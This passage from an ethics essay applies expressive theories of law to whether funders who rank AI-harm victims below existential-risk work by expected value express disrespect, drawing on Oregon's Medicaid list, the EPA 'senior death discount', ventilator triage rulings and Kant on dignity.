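In *On the Moral Foundations of Legal Expressivism*, Koppelman (2001) describes how Adler began with a simple moral theory on which only the satisfaction of people's preferences counts. Adler then added other considerations one at a time, including constraints on what people may do for the sake of good results and principles that apply only to governments. He did not find at any stage that the meaning of a law mattered in itself. An inferior legal status may damage people's self-respect, lower their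 social standing or cut them off from things they need, but these are effects, which may or may not follow. By this reasoning, an insulting message in a foundation's ranking would matter only through its effects on people.

Anderson and Pildes replied that Adler had confused expression with communication by treating punishing a crime as equivalent to uttering the sentence "this crime is wrong". If the two were equivalent, a judge could tell a vicious offender that the state condemned him and then let him go. The public would rightly think that the judge didn't mean it. Likewise, a funder who declares wrongful arrests urgent but never lets them affect his decisions has professed concern without expressing it.

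Adler then agreed that they had "failed to join issue". His rejoinder, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, distinguishes four things that people call an expressive theory of law. Such a theory may concern a law's linguistic meaning, its meaning in the sense in which dark clouds mean rain, its effect on the culture, or the attitudes it expresses. Adler had attacked only theories of linguistic meaning, and had neither challenged nor endorsed theories about attitudes, such as Anderson and Pildes's. His critique therefore applies to the objection that the ranking sends present victims an insulting message, but not to the objection that the funder acts on a disrespectful reason.

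That leaves Anderson and Pildes's theory intact, though nobody in this exchange has shown it to be true. Koppelman notes that two other scholars complain that Anderson and Pildes explain what expressive wrongs are without arguing that these wrongs matter in themselves. Premise 3 of the critics' argument, which holds that treating people on disrespectful principles is wrong in one respect, depends on expressive wrongs mattering in themselves.

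Koppelman tries to supply the argument with an imaginary King Rex, who stamps the papers of his Black and Jewish subjects in red, fines them for walking in the parks and proclaims them inferior. Nobody shares the king's views. A private fund repays every fine and compensates for any distress, and the victims' self-esteem is intact because they think Rex is an idiot. Koppelman thinks they plainly have something to complain about, though they would not if only effects counted. He adds a story that Thurgood Marshall, the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, liked to tell about himself. Some tourists who had wandered into the justices' private lift took him for the operator and asked for the first floor, and he played along. Koppelman says Marshall was insulted even though he seems to have enjoyed the episode, because otherwise the tourists would have had no reason to be embarrassed.

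Rex's subjects and Marshall all knew what had happened, whereas most present victims will never hear that anyone has ranked them. But the tourists in the lift story would have had the same reason for embarrassment if Marshall had been too deep in thought to notice their mistake. This makes premise 3 plausible for people who never find out, provided that the funder's principle expresses something like what the tourists expressed. That condition is premise 2, which neither story supports.

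### Does anyone need an expressive theory?

The philosopher Simon Blackburn agreed with much of what Anderson and Pildes said about particular cases but thought their theory superfluous. In *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, Blackburn (2001) calls expressive harm an "unnecessary mongrel" because it mixes talk of harm with the different idea that some ways of reasoning are impermissible. Anderson and Pildes say that teenagers who make a racket in a residential street at night to greet a friend express inconsiderateness. Blackburn replies that the teenagers acted on no principle about the neighbours. They simply failed to think of them, and courts can condemn that sort of failure without a theory of expression. A rule against such thoughtlessness may exist to prevent ordinary harm, as a speed limit does, and the police need not prove that a particular speeding driver endangered anyone.

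Blackburn also doubts that a contested action has a single public meaning. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three editors will publish a paper only if it is original, important and scholarly. Each editor thinks the paper fails on a different count, so all three vote to reject it, even though two of the three think it passes on each count. If the paper was about Derrida, its author may conclude that the journal thinks Derrida unimportant, when only one editor thinks so.

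Trustees' reasons can differ in the same way. Suppose three trustees vote for the catastrophe programme, one because it has the higher expected total, another because she thinks a different charity will fund the victims' programme, and the third because he doubts that the victims' programme works. Nobody could then say that the foundation had decided to leave the victims unaided in order to save more in expectation, since two of the three trustees voted for other reasons.

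To avoid reading too much into a decision, Blackburn proposes attributing a principle to a group only if we cannot credibly make sense of what the group openly affirms without it. A club that excludes everyone living south of a river does not look innocent if everyone there is Black and the club's purposes have nothing to do with rivers. By this standard, the principle behind an expected-value ranking is unusually easy to establish, because a foundation that publishes its totals and funds the highest one has announced it. The attitude that principle expresses is still disputed, and here Blackburn's doubt has force. Defenders think the ranking counts people equally, while Whittaker objects that it makes some people wait until the privileged are in danger.

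If we drop expression and ask only whose interests the funder failed to consider, as Blackburn suggests, the objection applies to some victims but not others. The foundation in the invented example did consider the 200 people whose deaths the victims' programme would prevent. It gave their lives full weight, and the programme still ranked lower. But the foundation left Lipps out of its calculation because it counted only lives. She could complain of neglect without mentioning attitudes, and the foundation could meet her complaint by counting welfare.

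He also charged Anderson and Pildes with inconsistency. On his reading of Gilbert, a group has an attitude only if its members have jointly and openly accepted it, yet Anderson and Pildes hold that a group can express an attitude without knowing it. Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, answers that people sometimes commit themselves by mistake. If somebody says that Amsterdam is ugly, and I mishear it as "lovely" and agree, I have mistakenly committed myself to the view that it is ugly. Similarly, a naive legislature might set up "separate but equal" schools out of respect for two cultural traditions. In a country with a racist history, the statute would express racism, and the legislature would have committed itself to that attitude unknowingly. If Strudler is right, an expected-value ranking cannot be defended on the ground that the people who wrote it sincerely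 took it for a form of equality.

### Strudler's judge

Strudler sums up Blackburn's challenge as "Why bother?" He replies by attacking consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an action depends on how good its consequences are. He says consequentialists can object to stigma because it does damage, but that they will recommend whatever amount of stigma has the best results, and cannot explain why it is acceptable to stigmatise a criminal but not an innocent person.

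His main argument is a thought experiment about a judge deciding whether to strike down Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. The judge fears that society is not ready, that unrest will follow, and that other people will end up inflicting more wrongful stigma than he would prevent now. So he considers creating a little wrongful stigma today to avoid more later. Strudler argues that the judge has slighted the people before him by reasoning this way, however he rules, because he is willing to sacrifice them for the benefit of others. A judge who looks for the rule with the best consequences does no better, since he has to take seriously the possibility that Jim Crow is that rule.

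The judge's case clearly resembles AI triage. He weighs present people against a larger number of future ones, and his fault is that he weighs them at all. If the argument carries over, a foundation slights present victims as soon as it starts calculating expected value, even if the calculation favors them.

But on that reading Strudler's argument condemns all triage. A surgeon with two hours can operate on one badly wounded soldier or on four others who need half an hour each. Whether she treats the one or the four, she lets the rest die for the benefit of those she treats. Tossing a coin wouldn't change this, because whoever loses the toss still goes without so that someone else can live. Refusing to think about the choice wouldn't help either, since somebody will still go without. If every available choice is an inexcusable slight, the fact that a choice is a slight gives her no reason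 to avoid it.

Strudler was writing about stigma, though, and his judge differs from the surgeon in two ways. The judge would inflict the wrong himself, since Jim Crow treats people with contempt and his ruling would keep it in force, whereas the surgeon has wounded nobody. The people in court also have a claim on the judge that he not do this to them, while no soldier has a claim to all of the surgeon's two hours. Once the argument accounts for these differences, it rules out mistreating some people for the sake of a better future for others. It doesn't rule out triage, so it doesn't count against the foundation either.

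The objection does apply to some decisions about AI. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing the detective who had him arrested on a false face match. Suppose a judge believed his claim was sound but dismissed it, fearing that a victory would provoke a backlash against rules on face recognition and so lead to more wrongful arrests later. That judge would be doing what Strudler's judge did. A company would be doing the same if it released a chatbot expecting it to harm some users, so as to learn from the harm before its systems became more powerful. Sam Altman's remark about getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low could be read this way, although he did not say that he expected anyone to be harmed.

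### Could someone who cared about them accept the reason?

Anderson and Pildes give only one example of rescue, in which white emergency workers at the scene of a disaster prefer to resuscitate white victims. The workers are at fault because they treat a victim's race as a reason to save her first. Nothing in Anderson and Pildes's discussion suggests that the workers would have expressed contempt by going first to wherever they could save the most people. To apply the theory to AI victims, we likewise have to look at the funder's reason.

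The reason in dispute is "leave these people unaided in order to save more in expectation". This wording is slightly unfair to the foundation. The son avoids unpleasantness by staying away from his mother, but the foundation doesn't need the 200 to die. If another donor rescued them, its plan would work just as well, and the foundation would presumably welcome this. Their deaths are a foreseen side effect of spending the money elsewhere. Anderson and Pildes allow for such cases in a footnote, where they say that a goal can be a good reason for an act provided the act has no unintended consequence that ought to weigh decisively against it. The foundation meets this condition if somebody with proper regard for the 200 could deny that their deaths are decisive.

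In the simplest case, where the money would certainly save either these 200 people or 800 others, someone who cares about the 200 could still choose to save the 800. She would find the choice terrible, but she can care about the 200 and still see that the 800 matter too. If she were the mother of one of the 200, we might expect her to save her own child. Anderson and Pildes can accept this, because they think the attitudes people owe one another depend on their relationship. A foundation does not have a parent's reason to favor one of the 200.

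The real choice is harder because the catastrophe programme has only a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference. If nobody yet knew who the 200 would be, and they could be any of the 8 billion people alive, the victims' programme would lower each person's risk of death by 1 in 40 million (200 ÷ 8 billion), and the catastrophe programme would lower it by 1 in 10 million. Anyone who wanted to stay alive would then choose the catastrophe programme, including the 200 themselves. Since the victims would once have accepted this reason, it is hard to describe it as contempt for them.

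But suppose the foundation also knows that the 200 belong to a group of 20,000 chatbot users in a suicidal crisis. The victims' programme gives each of these users a 1 in 100 chance of being saved, which is 100,000 times the chance the catastrophe programme gives her. Caring about people includes noticing such differences. A funder who noticed this one might still choose by the expected total, but he could no longer tell these users that his choice also gave them their best chance of survival.

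The verdict depends more on whether the beneficiaries are merely possible people than on the odds. If a hospital let a patient die so that it could spend the money on fertility treatment that would bring two children into the world, most of us would think the administrators callous, even if both children had long and happy lives. The administrators would have treated her death as something that new people could make up for. A foundation that lets 200 people die for a small chance that ten quadrillion others will come into existence acts on a similar reason. Preventing a catastrophe that would leave a vast population living badly is closer to rescue. Premise 2 is strongest when the catastrophe would leave nobody alive. A defender of the foundation would then have to argue that creating a life can be as good a reason as saving one, which many people who care about others do not believe.

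Premise 2 also includes the claim that the ranking may treat people as mattering "only as units of value". Anderson and Pildes offer critics limited help with this claim, because they say that their theory supplies the form of a constraint, while its content has to come from other values, such as equal concern or religious toleration. A utilitarian can accept their test and answer that proper regard for people consists in giving equal weight to each person's welfare, which is what the foundation does. Critics who think people are owed something more have to draw on values outside the theory to say what it is.

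Critics have a stronger argument if they say that a policy's meaning depends on history and on other practices. Strudler points out that "separate but equal" schools would mean something different in a society without a racist past. Many of the harms that critics of AI list fall on groups whom funders and officials have often put last. That alone does not make a new ranking insulting, since a fair procedure can also put them last. But the feminists' method of comparison suggests that a ranking can be insulting if it is applied only to some groups. For example, a foundation might give to its founder's old university and to an opera house without estimating the expected value of either, and ask for an estimate only when somebody proposes to help the wrongly arrested. The decision to require an estimate only for them would be insulting even if the arithmetic were flawless.

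If a funder's principle fails the test, Anderson and Pildes would put premise 3 more strongly than the critics need. They deny that expressive and material harms can go on one scale, so nobody could add the disregard to the deaths and pick the smaller sum. A principle that expresses contempt is ruled out before outcomes are compared, which spares the critics from having to say how many lives an insult is worth. But the foundation may still keep the programme if it can find a principle for it that someone with proper regard would accept, such as "rescue as many as we can of the people who now need it", just as a squeamish son should still stay at home if he is contagious. The foundation would have to act on this principle, not just cite it in the annual report. It would then leave possible people out of the total, and on some estimates of the risk, its money would go to the victims' programme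 instead.

### Companies, funders and advocates

Anderson and Pildes developed their theory mainly for states, but they say that their points about public meaning apply equally to individuals and nongovernmental groups. The examples of the beer bottles, the hospital visit and Marshall's tourists don't involve government either, so private foundations have no general exemption. But different agents owe people different attitudes. A democratic state must show equal concern and respect for everyone under its laws, so Lipps can ask a good deal of a government dividing up public money. Koppelman traces this to Rousseau and Hegel, for whom politics turns the human desire for recognition into a right. A donor who gives to one cause rather than another doesn't violate that right, but can still be contemptuous.

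Companies are in between. OpenAI does not owe the whole world equal concern, but it has a relationship with the people who use its products, and it may be the source of the danger. A user's friend might accept "We released it early because we would learn a lot" as a reason for releasing a clumsy spreadsheet tool. It is hard to imagine the friend accepting it for a product that the company knew was coaching teenagers towards suicide. Raine alleges that ChatGPT did this to his son, and whether OpenAI knew is for the courts to decide.

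An advocate of the ranking allocates no money, so we have to ask what else he is doing when he argues for it. Geoffrey Hinton's answer on CNN, taken as a reason, amounts to saying that he did not stand by Timnit Gebru because her concerns were less existentially serious than his. Someone with proper regard for Gebru would probably not accept this reason. Speaking up for her would have demanded little of him and taken nothing away from work on catastrophic risk, so he did not have to choose between them. Hinton later gave a different reason, that colleagues he trusted disagreed about the dispute. If that was his actual reason, his CNN remark was a poor answer and the charge of disregard is much weaker.

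Critics often direct this objection at a whole movement instead of a person, which is harder to justify on Gilbert's account of groups. Two strangers who follow the same trail at the same time are not hiking together, because neither has any claim on the other to continue. Similarly, longtermists who happen to favour the same ranking are not acting together unless they have joined a body that acts on it. By this standard, an institute with a board can express disregard for present victims, but "longtermism" cannot. Koppelman thinks the standard is too strict. He argues that a law that would not have passed without its supporters' racism is invalid, even if each supporter was racist independently and they never agreed on anything. Many donors might similarly neglect the wrongly arrested, each for his own bad reason, without ever acting as a group. Lipps would have a complaint against each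 of them, but she could not prove it from where the money went, because a donor with a good reason might have given to the same place.

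## When giving someone lower priority insults them

The first half of premise 2 is that ranking people lower expresses that they matter less. We can test this against rankings that governments and doctors have drawn up. Disabled and older people have protested that several of these are demeaning. Emergency departments also rank their patients, and although those who have to wait are often annoyed, they seldom feel insulted.

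### Oregon's priority list

Around 1990, Oregon planned to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor Americans, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked 709 treatments, each for a particular condition, and the state would pay for the first 587. According to a newspaper editorial, *Bush pulls plug; Oregon plan DOA* (1992), 120,000 people would have gained Medicaid, and the 122 excluded treatments included some for illnesses that go away without treatment.

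The state needed permission from the federal health department, which refused it on 3 August 1992. HHS (1992) cited "considerable evidence" that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life has less value than other people's. That premise conflicts with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had come into force the month before.

The evidence came from the commission's telephone survey of Oregonians about quality of life. People without a disability tend to underrate the lives of people who have one, and the commission itself had noticed that respondents who had been through a health problem thought it less severe than respondents who hadn't. Oregon's lawyers did not dispute that bias had affected the list, but said the effect was limited. HHS pointed to the state's own statistics, which showed that replacing the survey's figures with a constant value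 of 0.5 moved more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

Patients with the same disease could also rank very differently. Oregon put a liver transplant for cirrhosis at line 366, but if drinking had caused the cirrhosis, the transplant was at line 690 and Oregon would not pay for it. HHS would have accepted a medical reason for the difference, such as evidence that the operation fails in alcoholics, but found none.

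HHS did not object to ranking as such. It told Oregon that the state could consider the cost of treatments and other neutral factors that had no "particular exclusionary effect" on disabled people. Oregon amended its plan and won approval in March 1993. The approved plan covered every treatment down to line 568 and none of the 120 below it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*. The state still denied some patients coverage, but it had to give a different reason.

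The argument then moved to the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as a fraction. The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, complained in *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) that Oregon was still using QALYs. It also said it was inaccurate to describe disabled people as opponents of cost-effectiveness analysis in general. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, urged Oregon's legislators to ban the use of QALYs, and Disability Rights Oregon celebrates the resulting law in *Landmark Legislative Healthcare Wins for People with Disabilities*.

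The first Oregon plan also drew a complaint unrelated to disability. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* quotes at length a critic named Hadorn, who found that the plan ranked surgery for appendicitis just below splints for a jaw disorder, and surgery for ectopic pregnancy just below dental caps. The operations nearly always save the patient's life, but they cost so much more than splints or caps that their benefit per dollar came out about the same. This ranking was alarming and could have killed people. But Hadorn didn't say that it demeaned anyone with appendicitis, and it is hard to see how it could have, since the patients ranked low because surgery is expensive.

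### The "senior death discount"

American regulators put a money value on the deaths a rule would prevent so they can compare its benefits with its costs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had traditionally used one figure for everyone. *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (Seelye and Tierney, 2003) reported that two of the agency's studies included an alternative calculation, which used $3.7 million for a person under 70 and $2.3 million for anyone older.

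Critics called the lower value placed on older people's lives the "senior death discount". At a public hearing in Los Angeles, protesters wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. Senator Joe Lieberman wrote to the White House about its "disrespectful and disturbing attitude toward the lives of America's seniors" (letter reprinted in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, 2003). He also had the practical worry that lower estimated benefits would lead to weaker rules on pollution, which is especially dangerous to older people.

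In May 2003 Christie Whitman, who ran the EPA, announced that her agency had never based a decision on the discount applied to the value of older people's lives, and never would. John Graham, the White House official who had championed the discount, gave up the figure but still supported the idea behind it. The figure came from a 1982 British survey that suggested older people would pay less for safety. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003) reports that researchers had failed to reproduce the result in the United States, and that the survey's author no longer defended the number. On 30 May Graham told agencies to use the same value for all ages. Weinhold's *The Regulation Equation* (2006) explains that the government's revised guidance that September ruled out age adjustments of this kind.

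Graham still wanted agencies to count years of life as well as lives. He pointed out that recent rules had valued each year at $273,000 for people over 65 and $172,000 for younger people, because "the life-years of the elderly are precious". Even at the higher rate, the remaining years of someone over 65 with ten years left would be valued at $2.7 million, compared with $6.9 million for a younger person with 40 years left.

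Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) gives a better argument for age adjustment. It rejects the comparison with a lower value for Black lives because Black children don't grow up to be white adults, whereas every old person was once young. A lasting rule that favours the young therefore benefits everyone while they are young. This argument works less well for people who were already 75 in 2003, because they grew up when air pollution was barely regulated and encountered the rule only when it counted against them.

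### Ventilators and intensive care

When Covid-19 threatened to fill American hospitals in March 2020, disability groups filed federal complaints against several states' plans for rationing ventilators. Alabama's plan, written in 2010, said people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury might be "poor candidates for ventilator support". The complainants said this ruled out disabled people whether or not a ventilator would save them. Within days, HHS's civil rights office warned hospitals against rationing by stereotypes, by quality of life or by a person's relative "worth". Alabama said it had already replaced the plan, and agreed in April to take the old one off its websites.

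Germany had no law on who should get the last intensive-care bed. Doctors relied on recommendations from their professional associations, which listed other illnesses and "frailty" as signs that treatment was less likely to succeed. Nine people, most of them severely disabled, feared that these criteria would put them last and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make parliament act. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (December 2021), the court ruled for them, finding that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people from discrimination.

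The court allowed doctors to rank patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, because this "does not rely on appraising the worth of a human life". It rejected long-term survival as a criterion, because disabled people who have shorter lives, or whom doctors assume to have them, would regularly come last, and the aim would be "maximising human lifespans as such". In its summary, *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), the court added that human dignity forbids weighing life against life, but that parliament could still set criteria for scarce treatment.

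Parliament passed such a law in December 2022. Doctors were to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, two experienced doctors had to agree, and nobody could take a patient off a ventilator to give it to someone else. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), doctors sued, and in an order published on 4 November 2025 the court declared the law void because it restricted their freedom to practise their occupation and because the power to pass it belongs to the states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented.

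The federal and state disability commissioners stressed, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), that the court had decided on formal grounds without examining the substance. Its 2021 order still stands, so disabled people are still owed protection. In *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, called the ruling a disastrous signal. This is weak as a charge of disrespect, because a ruling about which parliament may legislate expresses nothing in particular about disabled people. But disabled people had lost a protection they had fought for, and they could object to that loss without claiming that the ruling was disrespectful.

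The alliance goes further than the court in opposing ranking. In its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* of April 2026, it argues that once several patients have a real prospect of surviving intensive care, nobody should compare their chances. A doctor would then have to give a patient with a 30 per cent chance the same priority as one with a 90 per cent chance, which would rule out ranking by expected value even between two patients in the same ward.

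### Traits and circumstances

An emergency department treats a woman having a heart attack before a man with a sprained ankle, even though he arrived just before her. If ten more patients like her come in, he may wait all night, but he would be wrong to conclude that the hospital thinks less of him. We can try four explanations of why the disabled Oregonian is in a different position.

The most obvious difference is that Oregon used a trait. A ranking by *trait* puts someone lower because of the kind of person she is, such as disabled, old or poor, while a ranking by *circumstance* considers her situation, such as how long she can safely wait, how likely the treatment is to work or what it costs. We can tell them apart by keeping the circumstances the same, changing the trait and checking whether the ranking changes. In Oregon, two people who needed the same transplant, with no evidence that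 it would work better for either, were more than 300 lines apart because one was an alcoholic. The man with the injured ankle, by contrast, was put lower because of his circumstances, and he would go first if he were the one having the heart attack.

The EPA's discount also fails this test, although old people do have fewer years left. It gave a healthy 71-year-old a lower value than a 69-year-old with a year to live. Counting life-years would have reversed that order, and is closer to ranking by circumstance. But the German court's concern about long-term survival shows that a circumstance can correlate so closely with a trait that people with the trait regularly come last.

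Ranking people by a trait is not always insulting, however. In 2021 many countries vaccinated old people against Covid-19 before young ones because age helped predict who was likely to die. A healthy 25-year-old who had to wait had no reason to feel slighted. A low rank is insulting when the people who set it think the trait makes someone less worth saving, as HHS found was the case in Oregon.

The second explanation is history. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised tens of thousands of people whom officials had classed as feeble-minded or insane, so disabled people had good reason to be suspicious when a state classed them as poor candidates for a ventilator. But older Americans protested against the EPA just as angrily without any comparable history, and *Reason* describes their lobbies as politically powerful. A ranking can therefore insult people without such a history,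 but history helps us interpret a ranking whose reason is unclear. Alabama's planners may have meant only that ventilators seldom save patients with advanced dementia, and more people might have read them that way if the past had been different.

A third possible explanation, that people feel insulted because they had no say, doesn't fit every case. The German complainants did argue that only a law passed by parliament would give disabled people any influence over the rules, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat now wants at least as much involvement as the medical associations. But the man with the ankle had no say either, and Oregon did consult the public, yet prejudice entered through its telephone survey. Consultation makes it more likely that somebody will notice an insulting assumption in time, but a ranking based on such an assumption is insulting even if people were consulted.

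The fourth explanation is that lower priority insults someone when nobody could decently tell them the reason for it. A nurse can tell the man with the ankle, "She will die if we don't see her now, and you won't." An Oregon official would have had to say, "We telephoned people who don't have your disability, and they didn't think much of your life." This explanation fits the cases best and is close to Anderson and Pildes's test of whether someone with proper regard for a person could accept the reason. But a reason can also be hard to give only because the news is bad. A doctor may struggle to tell a patient that the last bed is going to someone more likely to survive the night, but she would not be insulting him. The official's sentence would be insulting however gently he said it, because it is about what the listener's life is worth.

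### What expected value looks at

The foundation with ten million dollars does well on these tests. It puts the victims' programme second because that programme would save 200 lives and the other would save 800 in expectation. If we replaced the 200 chatbot users in crisis with any other 200 people, rich or poor, the order would stay the same. Numbers and probabilities are circumstances, and the foundation could tell a victim its reason: "With the same money we expect to save four times as many people." She might think the estimate absurd, or the chance of success too small to gamble on, but the reason doesn't imply that her life is worth less than anyone else's.

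Heinzerling (2000), a critic of valuing lives in money, gives this defence some support. *The Rights of Statistical People* objects that analysts had begun to value statistical lives differently by age, health, disability and wealth. Before that, she writes, we would have said we know nothing about statistical people except that they are human. She regards the new distinctions as discrimination and the older practice as a commitment to equal worth. A foundation that considers only the number of people follows the older practice.

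Counting possible people doesn't change this, though it may offend for another reason. Bostrom's assumptions give Angela Lipps the same weight as a person who might exist in a million years. The ranking therefore expresses that she matters only as much as somebody who may never be born, which can also hurt. Similarly, a man who tells his wife that she matters exactly as much as every other woman can hurt her without ranking her below anyone. In both cases the complaint is about being treated as equal to the wrong people, not about mattering less.

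The foundation's ranking could easily become insulting if it tried to be more precise by counting QALYs instead of lives. Many of the people the victims' programme would save are severely depressed, and QALY tables give a year of severe depression a low weight. If the weight is 0.5 and the depression lasts, the 200 lives count as 100. The foundation would then repeat Oregon's mistake by telling people in a suicidal crisis that saving them is worth half as much because they are unhappy. Saying this to people in that state would be especially cruel.

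This complicates the advice to count welfare so that people like Lipps get some weight. Someone has to judge how bad six months in jail is, and people who have never been to jail may judge it as unreliably as healthy Oregonians judged disability. A funder can reduce this risk by using welfare only to measure how much someone lost through an injury, and never to discount that person's life.

### When the harm follows social lines

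Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Alice Crary answer that a ranking can put the poor and the marginalised last without mentioning race or poverty. If AI mostly harms people whom society already neglects, then a rule that puts present victims second puts those people second. The law partly supports these critics. The German constitution forbids indirect as well as direct discrimination on the basis of disability, and HHS warned Oregon about exclusionary effects. But HHS also cited *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Tennessee cut the hospital days that Medicaid covered from 20 to 14, even though the cut hit disabled patients harder because they tend to need longer stays. An unequal effect can therefore be a reason to suspect that a ranking insults the people it puts last, but it doesn't prove that it does.

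It is also less clear than the critics suggest which way the effect runs. Face recognition makes far more errors with darker-skinned women than with white men, so a fund for wrongly arrested people would probably help a group with a long history of mistreatment. Chatbot users in crisis come from every class. The living beneficiaries of the catastrophe programme are all 8 billion of us, and most of humanity is poorer than the average American. If the foundation moves its money from American chatbot users to humanity at large, the typical beneficiary becomes poorer. (The sum that she gains in expectation is tiny, of course, and she would probably rather have the cash.)

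The critics have a stronger case when they object to the source of the numbers. At least 15 wrongful arrests after false face matches are known, but it seems likely that many other poor defendants never learned that software had picked them out, or took a plea deal and never found a reporter. An estimate based on the known cases would make the problem look small and so give its victims lower priority. The fault would lie in the inputs rather than the arithmetic, as it did when Oregon used a telephone survey.

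A poor count limits what a funder can claim for his ranking, but it doesn't show that expected value is insulting in itself, because a better count would correct the estimate. If he commissions five studies of the probability of catastrophe and none of how often police arrest the wrong person, he has decided whose losses are worth finding out about before he calculates anything, and he would be uncomfortable explaining that decision to Lipps.

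### Beckstead's remark

Defenders of the ranking have the most trouble with Nick Beckstead's remark, in his 2013 doctoral dissertation, that saving a life in a rich country may matter more because people there invent and produce more. The passage became notorious after Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, quoted it in essays against longtermism from 2021 onwards.

Beckstead called the remark only plausible, and he qualified it with "other things being equal". Defenders stress that qualification because other things are very unequal. Bednets save a life for around $4,000, while Heinzerling reports that the EPA valued preventing one American death at $5.8 million. Even if a donor could save an American for a tenth of that, the American's life would have to be 145 times as important as a life saved by bednets before the donor should prefer to save it. As a graduate student, Beckstead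 helped found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, which then focused on global poverty and whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

So it would be unfair to say that Beckstead wanted donors to abandon the poor. But his qualifications concern what a donor should do at today's prices, and they don't change his reason for favouring people in rich countries. If helping the chatbot user in Zurich and the one in Lagos cost the same and had the same chance of success, that reason would still favour the user in Zurich. Changing only where the two users live would change the choice, so the reason ranks people by a trait. This ranking repeats a long history in which rich countries treated African lives as expendable, and nobody could decently explain it to the user in Lagos. Beckstead's good works are evidence that he felt no contempt for her, but on Anderson and Pildes's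 account, a person's sincere feelings don't settle what his principle expresses.

The usual defence of Beckstead is that he was comparing the effects of saving people, not their worth. This distinction is real, and we accept it in some cases. Many countries vaccinated nurses early in 2021, partly because a healthy nurse can save other people, and few of those who waited felt demeaned. But nurses got priority for work they were doing in that emergency, and the people behind them in the queue could expect their care if they fell ill. The user in Lagos gets nothing from the Swiss user's productivity, because she will be dead. Beckstead's estimate may also be wrong even as a comparison of effects. People in rich countries produce more inventions but also more carbon emissions, and he would have to subtract the harm of the emissions from the benefit of the inventions.

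The remark matters beyond the comparison between countries because it follows from longtermism's central claim that all the consequences of an action matter. Those consequences include what a rescued person later invents or earns. A foundation that counts every consequence therefore cannot be indifferent to which 200 people it saves, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it looks only at numbers.

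Suppose that police wrongly jail an AI safety researcher for six months, as they jailed Lipps, and that the researcher's work does as much good per dollar as the catastrophe programme. If six months of that work costs $100,000, it does a hundredth as much good as the ten-million-dollar programme. It therefore saves eight expected lives among people now alive, or about ten million if possible people are counted. By this reckoning, a legal charity with time for one client should take the researcher and leave Lipps in jail, even if Lipps had been there three times as long.

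Most longtermists would recoil from this. They can reply that nobody can estimate such effects for individuals, and that a charity that sorted its clients by usefulness would lose the public's trust and do less good in the end. These replies are sensible, but they make the equal treatment of Lipps depend on poor data and public opinion. With a good enough estimate and a discreet enough charity, the researcher would go first again. The alternative is to refuse to count a person's usefulness when deciding whether to rescue her, whatever the estimates. A foundation that did this could honestly tell present victims that it ranks by numbers and not by traits, but it would have given up the principle that all consequences matter.

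## Dignity and putting a value on lives

The other half of premise 2 is that ranking people by expected value treats them only as units of value. Critics usually put this complaint in terms of dignity, an idea they take from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. We can replace a thing that has a price with something else of equal worth, but a thing that has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent.

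Kant recognised two kinds of price. Skill and diligence have a market price, because people need what they produce. Wit and a lively imagination have a "fancy price", because people enjoy them without needing them. Only morality, and human beings so far as they are capable of it, have dignity. Kant therefore held that we must never use a person merely as a means to our own ends. The word "merely" matters, because a passenger who uses a bus driver to get to work does him no wrong.

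On Kant's view, a person has dignity because she can act morally, but her survival is not worth more than everything else and may have to give way. He admired an honest man who would sooner die than help to slander an innocent person. He also held that we must never make a lying promise but may largely decide for ourselves whom to help and how much. A donor choosing between a crisis line and AI safety research uses nobody merely as a means, whichever she funds.

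### Ways of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson, who later worked out the expressive theory with Richard Pildes, built on Kant's distinction in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She argued that people value things in different ways, and not only to different degrees, as economists tend to assume. People use a saw, appreciate a painting, respect a stranger and love a child, and each of these involves different feelings and conduct. Someone who values a thing by using it puts it to her own purposes and trades it for whatever she likes better. That is a fine way to value a saw, but a man who valued his daughter that way would be making a mistake, however high a price he put on her.

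Anderson thought that this mistake is made about safety in *cost-benefit analysis*, which adds up in money what everyone would gain and lose from a policy and supports it if the gains are larger. Economists often use wages to estimate the value of preventing a death. Suppose a miner accepts an extra $500 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to his risk of dying. Ten thousand such miners would receive an extra $5 million in total for one expected death, so an economist might value preventing it at that amount. Anderson objected that many people take dangerous work because they have families to support. The miner's choice then shows how seriously he takes his duty to his children, and is weak evidence of how he values his life. She also argued that people who accept a risk at work may, as citizens, have good reasons to want a law against it.

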